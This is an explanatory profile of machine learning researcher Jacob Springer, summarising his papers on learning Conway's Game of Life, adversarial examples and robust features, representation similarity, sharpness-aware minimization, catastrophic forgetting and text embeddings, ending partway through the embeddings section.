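# Jacob Mitchell Springer: education, collaborators and research

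## Who is Jacob Springer, and what did he work on as an undergraduate?

Jacob Mitchell Springer is a machine learning researcher and PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, advised by Aditi Raghunathan. Most of his research concerns how neural networks, the trainable programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, respond to small changes in their inputs or internal numbers. His best-known result, reported with Goyal and colleagues in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), is that prolonging the first stage of a language model's training can make the model harder to adapt afterwards.

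Springer studied at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania as an honors major in computer science and mathematics. A 2020 Swarthmore news item, *Jacob Springer ’21 Receives Goldwater Scholarship*, places him in the class of 2021, his expected year of graduation. The affiliations on his papers roughly fit that date. A September 2020 paper lists him at Swarthmore, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), from February 2021, lists him at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in New Mexico.

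Springer probably moved to Carnegie Mellon for his PhD between 2021 and 2023. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Springer, Jacob M* shows that he was still publishing with Garrett Kenyon, his collaborator at Los Alamos, in 2022. His earliest joint paper with Raghunathan on a second ML Anthology page, *Springer, Jacob*, is a workshop paper from 2023. He was at Carnegie Mellon in May 2026, when *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) noted that he did part of the work as an intern at Apple. A paper from the same month credits him and Raghunathan with equal advising, so he was also supervising by then.

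The Goldwater Scholarship is a US award for college sophomores and juniors in the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. Springer was one of 396 winners in 2020, out of nearly 5,000 applicants. He told the college that he planned to do a PhD combining cognitive science and artificial intelligence and hoped to lead a research lab one day.

### Weights, training and adversarial examples

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts with random weights. The researcher feeds in examples, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), and nudges every weight in the direction that makes the loss smaller. That direction comes from the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The researcher repeats these steps thousands or millions of times.

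Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining is the first and longest, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to give the model a skill or a way of behaving. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including fine-tuning. The stages differ enormously in size. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, which Springer co-advised, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) started one experiment from a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Their fine-tuning runs on smaller models used at most 10 million tokens.

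Springer worked on adversarial examples at Los Alamos. These are inputs, typically images, changed so slightly that a person barely notices, yet a network that classified the original correctly gets the altered version wrong.

### A network that plays Life

As an undergraduate, Springer wrote *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* with Kenyon (2020). They wanted a task for which they could write down a correct network by hand and then check whether training would find it. They couldn't do this with image recognition, because nobody knows what the smallest correct network looks like.

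Conway's Game of Life does. It has no players, only a grid of cells that are alive or dead and a rule that updates all of them at once. Each cell has eight neighbors. If exactly three are alive, the cell is alive on the next step. If exactly two are alive, the cell stays as it is. Otherwise it is dead. (In Springer and Kenyon's version, everything beyond the edge of the board counts as dead.)

Their hand-built network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same small calculation at every cell. Write $N$ for the number of live neighbors and $c$ for the cell itself, 1 if alive and 0 if dead. The first layer computes two numbers:

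$$h_1 = \max(0,\; N + 0.1c - 3), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; N + c - 2)$$

The operation that replaces negative values with zero is the network's activation function, the step between layers that lets a network compute more than weighted sums. This particular one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a very common choice. The second layer then combines the two numbers as $\max(0,\; h_2 - 10h_1)$. Working through the cases shows why this is the rule of Life:

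| Cell now | Live neighbors | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (dead) |
| dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (dead) |
| alive | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 (alive) |
| dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 (alive) |
| alive | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 (alive) |
| dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 (dead) |
| alive | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 (dead) |

The second number picks out cells with enough live neighbors, and the first cancels the overcrowded ones.

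The network for one step of Life has 25 weights, counting biases (constants that a layer adds). The first layer has two filters, each with nine weights and a bias, which makes 20. The combining layer has 3, and the final layer, which pushes the result to 0 or 1, has 2. A network that predicts $n$ steps ahead has $n$ copies of the first two layers and a single final layer, for a total of $23n + 2$ weights in $2n + 1$ layers.

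So a network of this size can represent the rule perfectly, meaning that some setting of its 25 numbers computes it. That doesn't guarantee that the network can learn the rule, which requires small downhill steps from a random starting point to reach such a setting.

### How often training found the rule

Springer and Kenyon also trained networks of the same shape, starting from random weights instead of the hand-made ones. They trained 64 copies of each design, each on one million random boards of 32 by 32 cells. They counted a run as a success only if the trained network predicted every board perfectly, because they reasoned that a network this small could do so only by learning the rule itself.

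Three of the 64 minimal one-step networks (about 4.7%) learned the rule, and no minimal network succeeded for two or more steps. With three times as many filters in each layer, more than half of the one-step networks succeeded. Two-step networks needed four times as many filters to pass one half. For three, four and five steps, fewer than half succeeded even with 24 times as many, the most the computing budget allowed.

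The paper concludes that the necessary width grows quickly with the number of steps. The jump between two steps and three supports this, but the results beyond that are odd. At large widths, the four-step networks did better than the three-step ones, and the five-step networks did about the same as the three-step ones. Springer and Kenyon noted this and suggested either that noise and quirks of the data were responsible, or that three, four and five steps might be about equally hard. Either way, the evidence for a growth law is weak.

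They also tested how much the starting weights matter. They took the starting weights of one minimal network that had learned the rule, flipped the sign of one randomly chosen weight, and retrained the network. In 128 such runs, about 20% failed to learn the rule. With four to six flips, more than half failed. Adding a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25 to every starting weight made about 36% fail.

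More surprisingly, when they flipped one sign in the finished solution and resumed training, about 90% of runs never recovered. Training succeeded far less often from this network, which still had 24 of its 25 numbers right, than from the slightly damaged random weights. These results all come from one successful network, so the percentages may not apply to other lucky starts.

Success also depended on the density of live cells on the training boards. In the main experiment this density varied at random from board to board. When Springer and Kenyon fixed it at 35%, the minimal one-step network succeeded 14% of the time, roughly double its success rate at 40% and triple its rate at 30%. They suspected that the true optimum is near 38%, the density at which a cell has the best chance of being alive one step later. They reasoned that such boards contain the most cases in which a cell's fate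 depends on having exactly two or three live neighbors. On a very sparse board nearly every cell dies, and the gradient pushes the network toward predicting death everywhere. Some of their networks did end up making that prediction. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### Lottery tickets

To explain why a wider network would help if the extra weights are unnecessary, Springer and Kenyon draw on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. Researchers had found that they could often delete 90% or more of a trained network's weights with little loss of performance. Frankle and Carbin suggested that a large network contains, from the start, a few small subnetworks whose random weights happen to be good starting points for training. Each of these "winning tickets" could match the full network's performance if trained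 alone from the same starting weights. On this view, a big network succeeds mainly because it has many subnetworks, and so a better chance of containing a winning ticket.

Tripling the width of a minimal network gives many more than three tries at success. The wider network has six filters in its first layer and three in its second, so there are 45 ways to pick a minimal network out of it (two filters from the six, one from the three). These overlap, so one can't calculate the odds as if they were 45 independent tries. For comparison, three independent tries with a 4.7% chance each would give about a 13% chance of success, well short of the 50% that Springer and Kenyon saw.

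The sensitivity to single sign flips also fits the hypothesis, since a subnetwork that depends on lucky starting weights should be easy to disrupt. But this support is indirect, because Springer and Kenyon did not find the small subnetwork inside a wide network that had learned Life, reset it to its starting weights and train it alone. They claimed only that their networks show many of the characteristics the hypothesis predicts.

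### The 2026 reply

A footnote that looks more important now than it did in 2020 describes a reviewer's comment on the Life paper. The reviewer pointed out that an even smaller network can compute Life if it uses a different activation function and adds the original board back in before the last step. Springer and Kenyon replied that their network was minimal for a traditional design with ReLU, which left open how much of the difficulty came from ReLU.

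In June 2026, Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, kept the minimal one-step design but changed the activation function. They suspected that ReLU suits the task badly, because the correct output goes from dead to alive and back to dead as the number of live neighbors increases, while ReLU never decreases. Their main alternative was a second-degree polynomial, $w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2$, whose coefficients the network learns along with its weights. They also tried PReLU, a version of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a learnable slope instead of setting them to zero, and several fixed functions, including squaring and SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero.

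| Activation function | What training could change | Trainable numbers | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | everything | 34 | 128 of 128 |
| Polynomial | all but the later layers' weights | 29 | 128 of 128 |
| Polynomial | weights and biases only | 25 | 78% of 128 |
| PReLU | everything | 28 | 124 of 128 |
| PReLU | all but the later layers' weights | 23 | 128 of 128 |
| SiLU | weights and biases | 25 | 94% of 16 |
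| Squaring | weights and biases | 25 | 94% of 16 |
| ReLU | weights and biases | 25 | 0 of 16 |

The result doesn't depend on the polynomial's few extra numbers, since the networks with SiLU and squaring have the same 25 weights as the original. SiLU is also an off-the-shelf function that nobody designed for Life, which partly answers the concern that Ahmed and Davis chose the polynomial with the answer in mind.

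The two papers' success rates are not strictly comparable. Ahmed and Davis used boards that wrap around at the edges, set half the cells alive by default, and stopped a run as soon as the network was perfect on a fixed set of test boards twice in a row. But ReLU failed in their setup too, and zero successes out of 16 is about what one would expect if the success rate were near 5%.

Springer and Kenyon wrote in 2020 that "gradient-based optimization methods require networks to have large degrees of overcompleteness", meaning many more weights than the task needs. As a general statement this is wrong, at least for one step of Life, because the same optimizer nearly always succeeds on a network of the same size with a better activation function. This also somewhat weakens the lottery ticket explanation. If minimal networks can learn the rule almost every time, a shortage of tickets at most describes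 what goes wrong with ReLU. Springer and Kenyon's more cautious claim, that small networks might need other training methods, has held up better.

The narrower findings still hold. Minimal ReLU networks can represent Life but rarely learn it. Training also remains sensitive to the starting point. In Ahmed and Davis's comparison, flipping signs hurt retraining even more for SiLU networks than for ReLU networks, although they had to use ReLU networks of double width to get enough successes to study. The evidence on the share of live cells is mixed. The polynomial network learned the rule in all 16 runs at most densities, but its success rate fell to 81% when 30% of cells were alive, and every network failed when 95% were alive. Ahmed and Davis had too few ReLU successes to confirm or refute the optimum near 38%.

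It is also unclear which property of the activation function helps. Ahmed and Davis suggest that smoothness may help, but PReLU has a sharp corner at zero and did as well as the polynomial.

They also tested only one step. The most striking failures in 2020 were at three or more steps, where even very wide networks mostly did not learn. A polynomial network for five steps would apply its activation function ten times in a row before the final layer, and numbers that are squared repeatedly tend to explode or vanish. The network might still train well, but the one-step result is little evidence that it would.

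## What did his research with Garrett Kenyon and Melanie Mitchell find about adversarial examples?

Apart from the Game of Life paper, most of Springer's work with Garrett Kenyon was about adversarial examples. Kenyon is a physicist turned neuroscientist at Los Alamos. *The Mind in the Machine* (Hutterer, 2022) describes his efforts to build vision systems that work more like brains. Melanie Mitchell, who joined them for three papers in 2021, is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a center for research on complex systems. The institute's page *Melanie Mitchell* lists her interests as abstraction, analogy-making and visual recognition in AI. She and Kenyon had been publishing together since 2013, according to the list of papers on her own site, *Melanie Mitchell*.

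### Two early papers

In 2018, when Springer was already affiliated with both Swarthmore and Los Alamos, he, Strauss and colleagues tested a classifier based on sparse coding in *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples*. Sparse coding describes each image as a sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary. Their version has several layers, and the higher layers feed back to the lower ones until the description settles. The classifier had to tell photos of the actress Halle Berry from photos of other people, in a test set of 150. They made adversarial examples using one conventional network, and these sharply reduced the accuracy of four other conventional networks but barely changed that of the sparse coding classifier.

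They offered two reasons. The dictionary has to reconstruct faces in general, so it depends less on quirks that happen to separate one class from another. The feedback also tends to pull a slightly altered image back to the same description. Both reasons are plausible, but the test was small, and its adversarial examples targeted a different kind of network. The test therefore shows only that those examples didn't transfer, not that the classifier would resist a direct attack.

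Springer also worked on models of code with Bryn Marie Reinstadler and Una-May O'Reilly at MIT. Their paper *STRATA* (2021) examines a network that predicts the name of a piece of code from its contents. The network stores an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts. They compared the length of each embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) with how often the token appears in the training data. Rare tokens had short embeddings and fairly common tokens had long ones, but the most common tokens had short ones again. They suggested that a rare token gives the network too few examples to learn from, while a token that appears everywhere does little to distinguish programs. They found the pattern in three Java datasets and one Python dataset, and expected it in models of ordinary language too, but didn't test that.

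### Robust and non-robust features

The papers with Mitchell start from a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain subtle patterns that predict the class, that networks learn these patterns, and that a small change to an image can overturn them. On this view, adversarial examples are a side effect of learning real patterns in the data.

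Springer and colleagues adapted the definitions from that paper. Suppose there are two classes, and let $y$ be 1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature $f$ is a number that the network computes from an image $x$. (They use the units of the penultimate layer, just before the network picks a class. Researchers call the activity of this layer the network's representation of the image.) The feature is useful if, on average, it points toward the right class:

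$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still does so after the worst possible change $\delta$ to each image, up to a size limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. For example, suppose $y \cdot f(x)$ averages 0.3, but a small change to any image can lower it by 0.5. The feature is useful, but its worst-case average is −0.2, so it is non-robust.

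Ilyas and colleagues had shown that non-robust features can account for much of a network's accuracy. These features might respond to artifacts, meaning statistical quirks of a dataset that are unrelated to the object in the picture, or to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such a piece may look like noise to a person when isolated, and a small change can disrupt it, but it predicts "dog" because it is part of a dog. Springer and colleagues hypothesized that many non-robust features are of this second kind, and described them as "entangled" with robust features.

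### Testing for entanglement

Their test needs a classifier that uses only non-robust features and a set of images in which only robust features help. If non-robust features respond only to artifacts, the classifier should do no better than chance on those images. If it does better, the two kinds of feature must overlap.

Springer and colleagues made the classifier's training set by giving every image a random new label, then changing the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it that label. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat" and still look like a dog. Across the whole set, only the subtle changes predict the label, so a new network trained on these images should learn only non-robust features.

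The test images require a robust network, which they made by adversarial training. At each step, this method looks for the small change to each image that most increases the loss $L$, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

A larger $\varepsilon$ gives a more robust network, and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives an ordinary one. For each original test image, they took another image at random and altered it until the robust network's penultimate layer responded almost the same way to both. This "robustified" image keeps the original's label. Because the starting image was random, what remains of it doesn't help predict the label on average, so only the robust network's features are useful for classification.

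Logan Engstrom and colleagues had pointed out a gap in this design in the earlier work. A change that pushes a dog picture toward "cat" may add a trace of something robustly cat-like. The classifier could then learn some robust features and score above chance because of them, rather than because of non-robust features.

Springer and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier as a control, again with a method from Ilyas and colleagues. They replaced the random labels with a fixed swap, so that, for example, every dog was labeled "cat" and every cat was labeled "frog". The visible animal now predicts a consistently wrong label, so any robust features this classifier uses push it toward wrong answers on the test images. Any accuracy above chance must come from non-robust features, and the score is a lower bound on how much they contribute.

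They ran the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and on ImageNet-9, a set of animal photos in nine classes. The table gives accuracy on the original test images and the range of accuracy across robustified sets made with $\varepsilon$ from 1/16 to 1.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, robustified | ImageNet-9, original | ImageNet-9, robustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
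| Ordinary | 94.1% | 56.3–79.9% | 94.8% | 47.2–76.3% |
| Random labels | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Swapped labels (control) | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

On ImageNet-9, the control scores about twice the chance rate, which is good evidence that some non-robust features overlap with robust ones. The evidence on CIFAR-10 is much weaker, because the control scores only one to four percentage points above chance. Since the control is a lower bound, the true overlap on CIFAR-10 may be larger, but the experiment can't measure by how much.

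The ImageNet-9 results also suggest that the control was necessary. The random-label classifier did better as the robustified images came from more robust networks, rising from 24.3% to 31.4%, while the control stayed roughly flat. Leaked robust features would produce this pattern. (Springer and colleagues wrote that accuracy falls as $\varepsilon$ rises, which doesn't match their own ImageNet-9 figures for this classifier.)

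Artifacts may still be part of the explanation, but according to the paper, some adversarial changes that look like noise act on parts of meaningful patterns.

### Why slightly robust networks share the most features

An ordinary network also seems to share more features with a slightly robust network than with another ordinary one. In tests with the same CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of those built from another ordinary network's features and 79.9% of those built from a slightly robust network's features ($\varepsilon = 1/16$). When the features came from a network with $\varepsilon = 1$, accuracy was 56.3%.

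Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon followed this up in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (NeurIPS 2021), which used the transfer of adversarial examples to compare networks. In a targeted transfer, an image altered to make one network give a particular wrong answer makes another network give the same wrong answer. This is much harder than causing just any mistake, and it suggests that the two networks use similar information in a similar way.

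They chose 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class, and gave each a random wrong class as its target. The source networks, on which they made the examples, were all copies of one convolutional design, ResNet50, trained to different levels of robustness. The networks they tested included VGG16, an older convolutional design, and ViT, which uses the transformer architecture familiar from language models. They also tested CLIP, a transformer that learned to match images with captions instead of ImageNet labels. These are the success rates with logit loss, the most effective of the three loss functions they compared at slight robustness:

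| Network tested | Ordinary source | Source with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Source with $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Transfer might succeed because two networks share many features, or because they share a few that are especially easy to change. To find out which, Springer and colleagues altered images so that the source network's penultimate layer responded as it would to a different picture. They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the other network's penultimate layer matched its own response to that picture. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For VGG16, the average score was 0.333 with an ordinary source, 0.528 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 0.333 again at $\varepsilon = 5$. For ViT, it rose from 0.066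 to about 0.2 and then fell to 0.086.

These scores are meaningful only when compared within one network. With an ordinary source, CLIP scored 0.529, higher than VGG16, even though almost no targeted examples transferred to CLIP. But the scores rose and then fell in all twelve networks they tested, peaking at roughly the levels of robustness where targeted transfer worked best.

Adversarial images are better at fooling other networks when the network used to make them is slightly robust, but too much robustness hurts. Many small features of a dog predict "dog", and two ordinary networks may learn different ones, so an image that exploits one network's features may leave the other's unchanged. A slightly robust network has to use larger patterns, which contain many of the small features that ordinary networks use, so changing those patterns affects most other networks too. Springer and colleagues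 suggest that training for still more robustness discards many of the fragile features, so changes aimed at the remaining ones no longer affect the features that ordinary networks depend on.

They presented the last step as a hypothesis and did not identify the discarded features, but one other result supports it. When the network under test was itself very robust, transfer improved substantially as the source became more robust, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

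The main limitation is that every ImageNet source network was a ResNet50. Training many robust networks would have taken too much computation, so Springer, Kenyon and Mitchell had to rely on existing ones. They reported consistent results on CIFAR-10 and acknowledged that an attacker could use the finding against real systems.

### Do robust networks converge?

If a slightly robust network shares features with many ordinary ones, robust networks of different designs might also resemble each other. Springer studied this with Haydn Jones, Kenyon and Juston Moore of Los Alamos. The first problem was how to measure resemblance. A common measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Show both networks the same images and record their responses in two tables, $A$ and $B$, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, shifted so that every column averages zero. Then

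$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|B^\top A\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when neurons in one network rise and fall together with neurons in the other.

Jones (2022) gives an example of the flaw in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*. One network might detect cats by their ears and another by their tails. Since most photos with cat ears also contain a tail, the two networks respond to mostly the same photos, and CKA rates them as similar even though they use entirely different features.

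The remedy is to apply the procedure that produced the robustified images to any network. For example, one could alter an image of a toucan until the tail-detecting network responds as it would to a cat. The result is roughly a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear-detecting network doesn't respond to it. Across nine network designs trained on ImageNet, similarity averaged 0.67 on ordinary photos and was much lower on these "inverted" images.

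Jones, Springer, Kenyon and Moore (2022) again found, in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, that networks became more similar as they became more robust. They concluded that robust networks tend toward a universal set of representations, whatever their design. Jones calls this a "modified universality hypothesis", after the older idea that all networks learn much the same features from the same data. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently found a similar result in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. In their comparison of four designs on CIFAR-10, adversarial training made even networks of different designs much more alike in which changes to an image leave their responses unaffected.

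The New Mexico Consortium's *A New Method for Understanding How Artificial Intelligence Works* suggested that researchers might not need to spend as much time exploring new designs. Jones hoped that studying one robust network could reveal something about every other network.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested how far the result extends. They added three other measures of similarity, two more datasets (CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet), and a comparison of the networks' predictions. On the full ImageNet, representations became more similar as robustness increased by all four measures, so the 2022 result did not depend on using CKA. On the other two datasets, ordinary images showed no consistent trend, and only a measure based on each image's nearest neighbors rose significantly with robustness. On inverted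 images, similarity increased with robustness on all three datasets, which supports the narrower claim that robust networks come to use similar features.

On ordinary images, two robust networks agreed on the class less often than two ordinary networks did. This may be partly because robust networks make more mistakes, and two networks can choose different wrong classes. But Klabunde and colleagues found that the final layer, which turns the representation into a class, was also partly responsible. They removed it from highly robust ImageNet networks and trained a new one on the same representations. The new versions were less accurate than the originals but agreed with each other more than the originals had, and usually more than ordinary networks did. The exceptions were pairs that included the smallest ResNet, whose new final layer performed poorly.

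## What did he study in the first years of his PhD at Carnegie Mellon?

Springer's adviser, Aditi Raghunathan, is an assistant professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon who works on making AI systems more reliable. According to TWIML AI's *Aditi Raghunathan*, she is "particularly interested in uncovering the root causes" of failures in the most advanced models. She finished her PhD at Stanford in 2021, and in 2022 she received an early-career fellowship to work on AI that can handle conditions outside the controlled settings where it was developed, such as unexpected roadworks for a self-driving car. Schmidt Sciences' page *Aditi Raghunathan* lists three papers with Springer among the fellowship project's results.

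Springer changed subject with these papers. One is about image classifiers, and the other two are about language models. Everything else listed from 2023 to 2025 on his page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is also about language models.

### Sharpness

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed that training should also consider how fast the loss rises around those weights. They defined the sharpness at weights $w$ as the largest rise in the loss $L$ that a small change $\epsilon$ to the weights can cause:

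$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w)$$

For example, suppose two networks both have a loss of 0.10. If the worst change of size $\rho$ raises the loss to 0.12 in one network and to 0.90 in the other, their sharpness is 0.02 and 0.80.

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, minimizes the loss at the worst nearby point:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the small change is to the weights instead of the image. Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one uphill step and then updates the weights:

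$$\tilde{w} = w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|_2}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde{w})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. SAM calculates the gradient at the uphill point $\tilde{w}$ but applies it to the original weights $w$. Each update takes two gradient calculations instead of one, so Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run twice as long in their comparisons. SAM still did better, for example cutting one classifier's error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%.

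### Features that ordinary training neglects

Researchers developed SAM because they believed that networks with low sharpness do better on new data. Later research cast doubt on this, because some sharp solutions do well and some flat ones do badly. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) instead asked whether SAM changes which features a network learns.

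Neural networks trained with the ordinary method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), tend to learn the simplest feature that is good enough. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a network can classify most images correctly from either the bird or the background and learn the other poorly. It then does badly on images where only the neglected feature is useful.

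Springer led the study. He and his co-authors measured how well a network had learned a feature by keeping the network's representation fixed and training a new final layer to predict only that feature, on images in which the two features were unrelated. The table shows the average error over four runs. The "easier" feature is the one that SGD learned better.

| Dataset (easier / harder feature) | Easier, SGD | Easier, SAM | Harder, SGD | Harder, SAM |
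|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair color / gender) | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds (bird / background) | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST (digit / vehicle) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST (digit / clothing) | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

Models trained with SAM learned the harder feature better on CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST. On the other two datasets, the harder feature improved by only about as much as results varied between runs, and the easier feature improved more. The table is therefore better evidence that SAM improves features in general than that it favors hard ones.

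To find out why SAM helps, Springer and colleagues built a small network that keeps an easy feature $\Phi_e$ and a hard feature $\Phi_h$ separate until the last layer, which adds them up as $v_e\Phi_e + v_h\Phi_h$. Apart from its sign, the contribution of one example to the gradient is

$$\sigma\big(-y(v_e\Phi_e + v_h\Phi_h)\big)\,\big(v_e\nabla\Phi_e + v_h\nabla\Phi_h\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct class (1 or −1) and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The $\sigma$ factor is close to zero when the network is confident and correct. Once the easy feature gives the right answer, then, most examples hardly affect training, and the network has little left from which to learn the hard feature.

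SAM's uphill step lowers $v_e$ relative to $v_h$, because the easy feature keeps the loss low. This gives confident examples more weight. Suppose the easy feature contributes 4 toward the right answer and the hard feature contributes 0.5, so the $\sigma$ factor is about 0.01. If the uphill step cuts the easy feature's contribution to 1, the factor rises to about 0.18. The step also gives the hard feature a larger share of the second bracket, so each update improves it relatively more.

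They then added these two effects artificially to SGD training. Either effect alone improved the hard feature, and together they matched the benefit of a simplified SAM that perturbs only the last layer. They also saw the reweighting of examples on CelebA and Waterbirds, but could not check whether hard features got a larger share there, because real networks don't keep their features separate.

They also tested the networks on DomainBed, a benchmark with unfamiliar kinds of images such as sketches or clip art, after retraining only the last layer on the new kind of image. Networks trained with SAM were typically one to three percentage points more accurate than those trained with SGD.

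*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026), a later theoretical paper, suggests that the effect may be temporary. It studies very simple networks in which each input number has its own chain of weights. Two-layer networks trained with SAM relied on the weaker inputs early in training and on the stronger ones later. If the loss went to zero, they reached the same kind of solution as with ordinary gradient descent. This fits the idea that SAM helps networks learn neglected features, but the benefit may depend on when training stops. However, "weaker" here means numerically smaller, not harder to learn, and much of the theory covers training on a single example. Springer later returned to SAM as a way to pretrain language models.

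### Forgotten abilities that come back

Suhas Kotha, another researcher in Raghunathan's group, led Springer's first paper on language models, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (ICLR 2024). Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on something new. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that the model may misidentify the task in the prompt, rather than having its old abilities overwritten, which is the obvious explanation. A language model has to infer its task from the prompt, and fine-tuning may make it too likely to infer one of the tasks in the fine-tuning data.

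For example, a model fine-tuned to summarize news stories might receive a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word. It might summarize the list instead of translating the last word, even though fine-tuning may not have made its French any worse.

The main evidence is that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper for this finding. Changing the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so an ability that returns this way can't have been erased. This doesn't show that fine-tuning never erases anything, because an ability that no prompt tried so far has restored may be gone, or may need a prompt nobody has found.

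Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) later measured how much knowledge survives fine-tuning in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, which seems too fast for the model to have lost so many facts.

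To check, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this after the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% when they did it at the end. The retraining data didn't include the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them. Unlike a new prompt, though, retraining changes the weights.

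Palit and colleagues found that temporary and lasting losses can occur together. They trained a model on facts about two sets of invented people, A and B, with the answers (home cities, for example) drawn from a separate list for each set. They fine-tuned it on facts about new people, with answers from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined.

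They traced the collapse to wording that the facts share. The model represents questions about different people's home cities in similar ways, so learning the new answers shifts its representations of all such questions in the same direction, toward B's list. This hides the facts about A but leaves the differences between them mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift starts to interfere with them, and further training partly reverses it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

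OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text, recovered its recall of old facts during fine-tuning on invented people but not during fine-tuning on real products. After fine-tuning on real products, removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix still restored most of the old facts. These results support the central claim of the 2024 paper, that a model can perform poorly after fine-tuning while its abilities remain intact. But the slow decline is a real loss of individual facts, which limits that claim. The evidence on pretrained models comes from this one model and covers recall of facts, not skills such as translation.

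### Reading a text twice

Springer next led *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how to get better text embeddings from models that process text from left to right, as most chatbots do. A text embedding represents a whole text as a list of numbers, so that a search engine can look for documents whose lists are similar to the query's.

Such a model computes a list of numbers at each token, using only that token and the ones before it. A common way to embed a text is to average these lists. In "She loves summer but dislikes the heat," the numbers for the first three words don't depend on the rest of the sentence, so they are the same as in "She loves summer for the warm evenings." If each word is one token, three of the seven lists in each average are identical, which makes the two sentences look more alike than they should.

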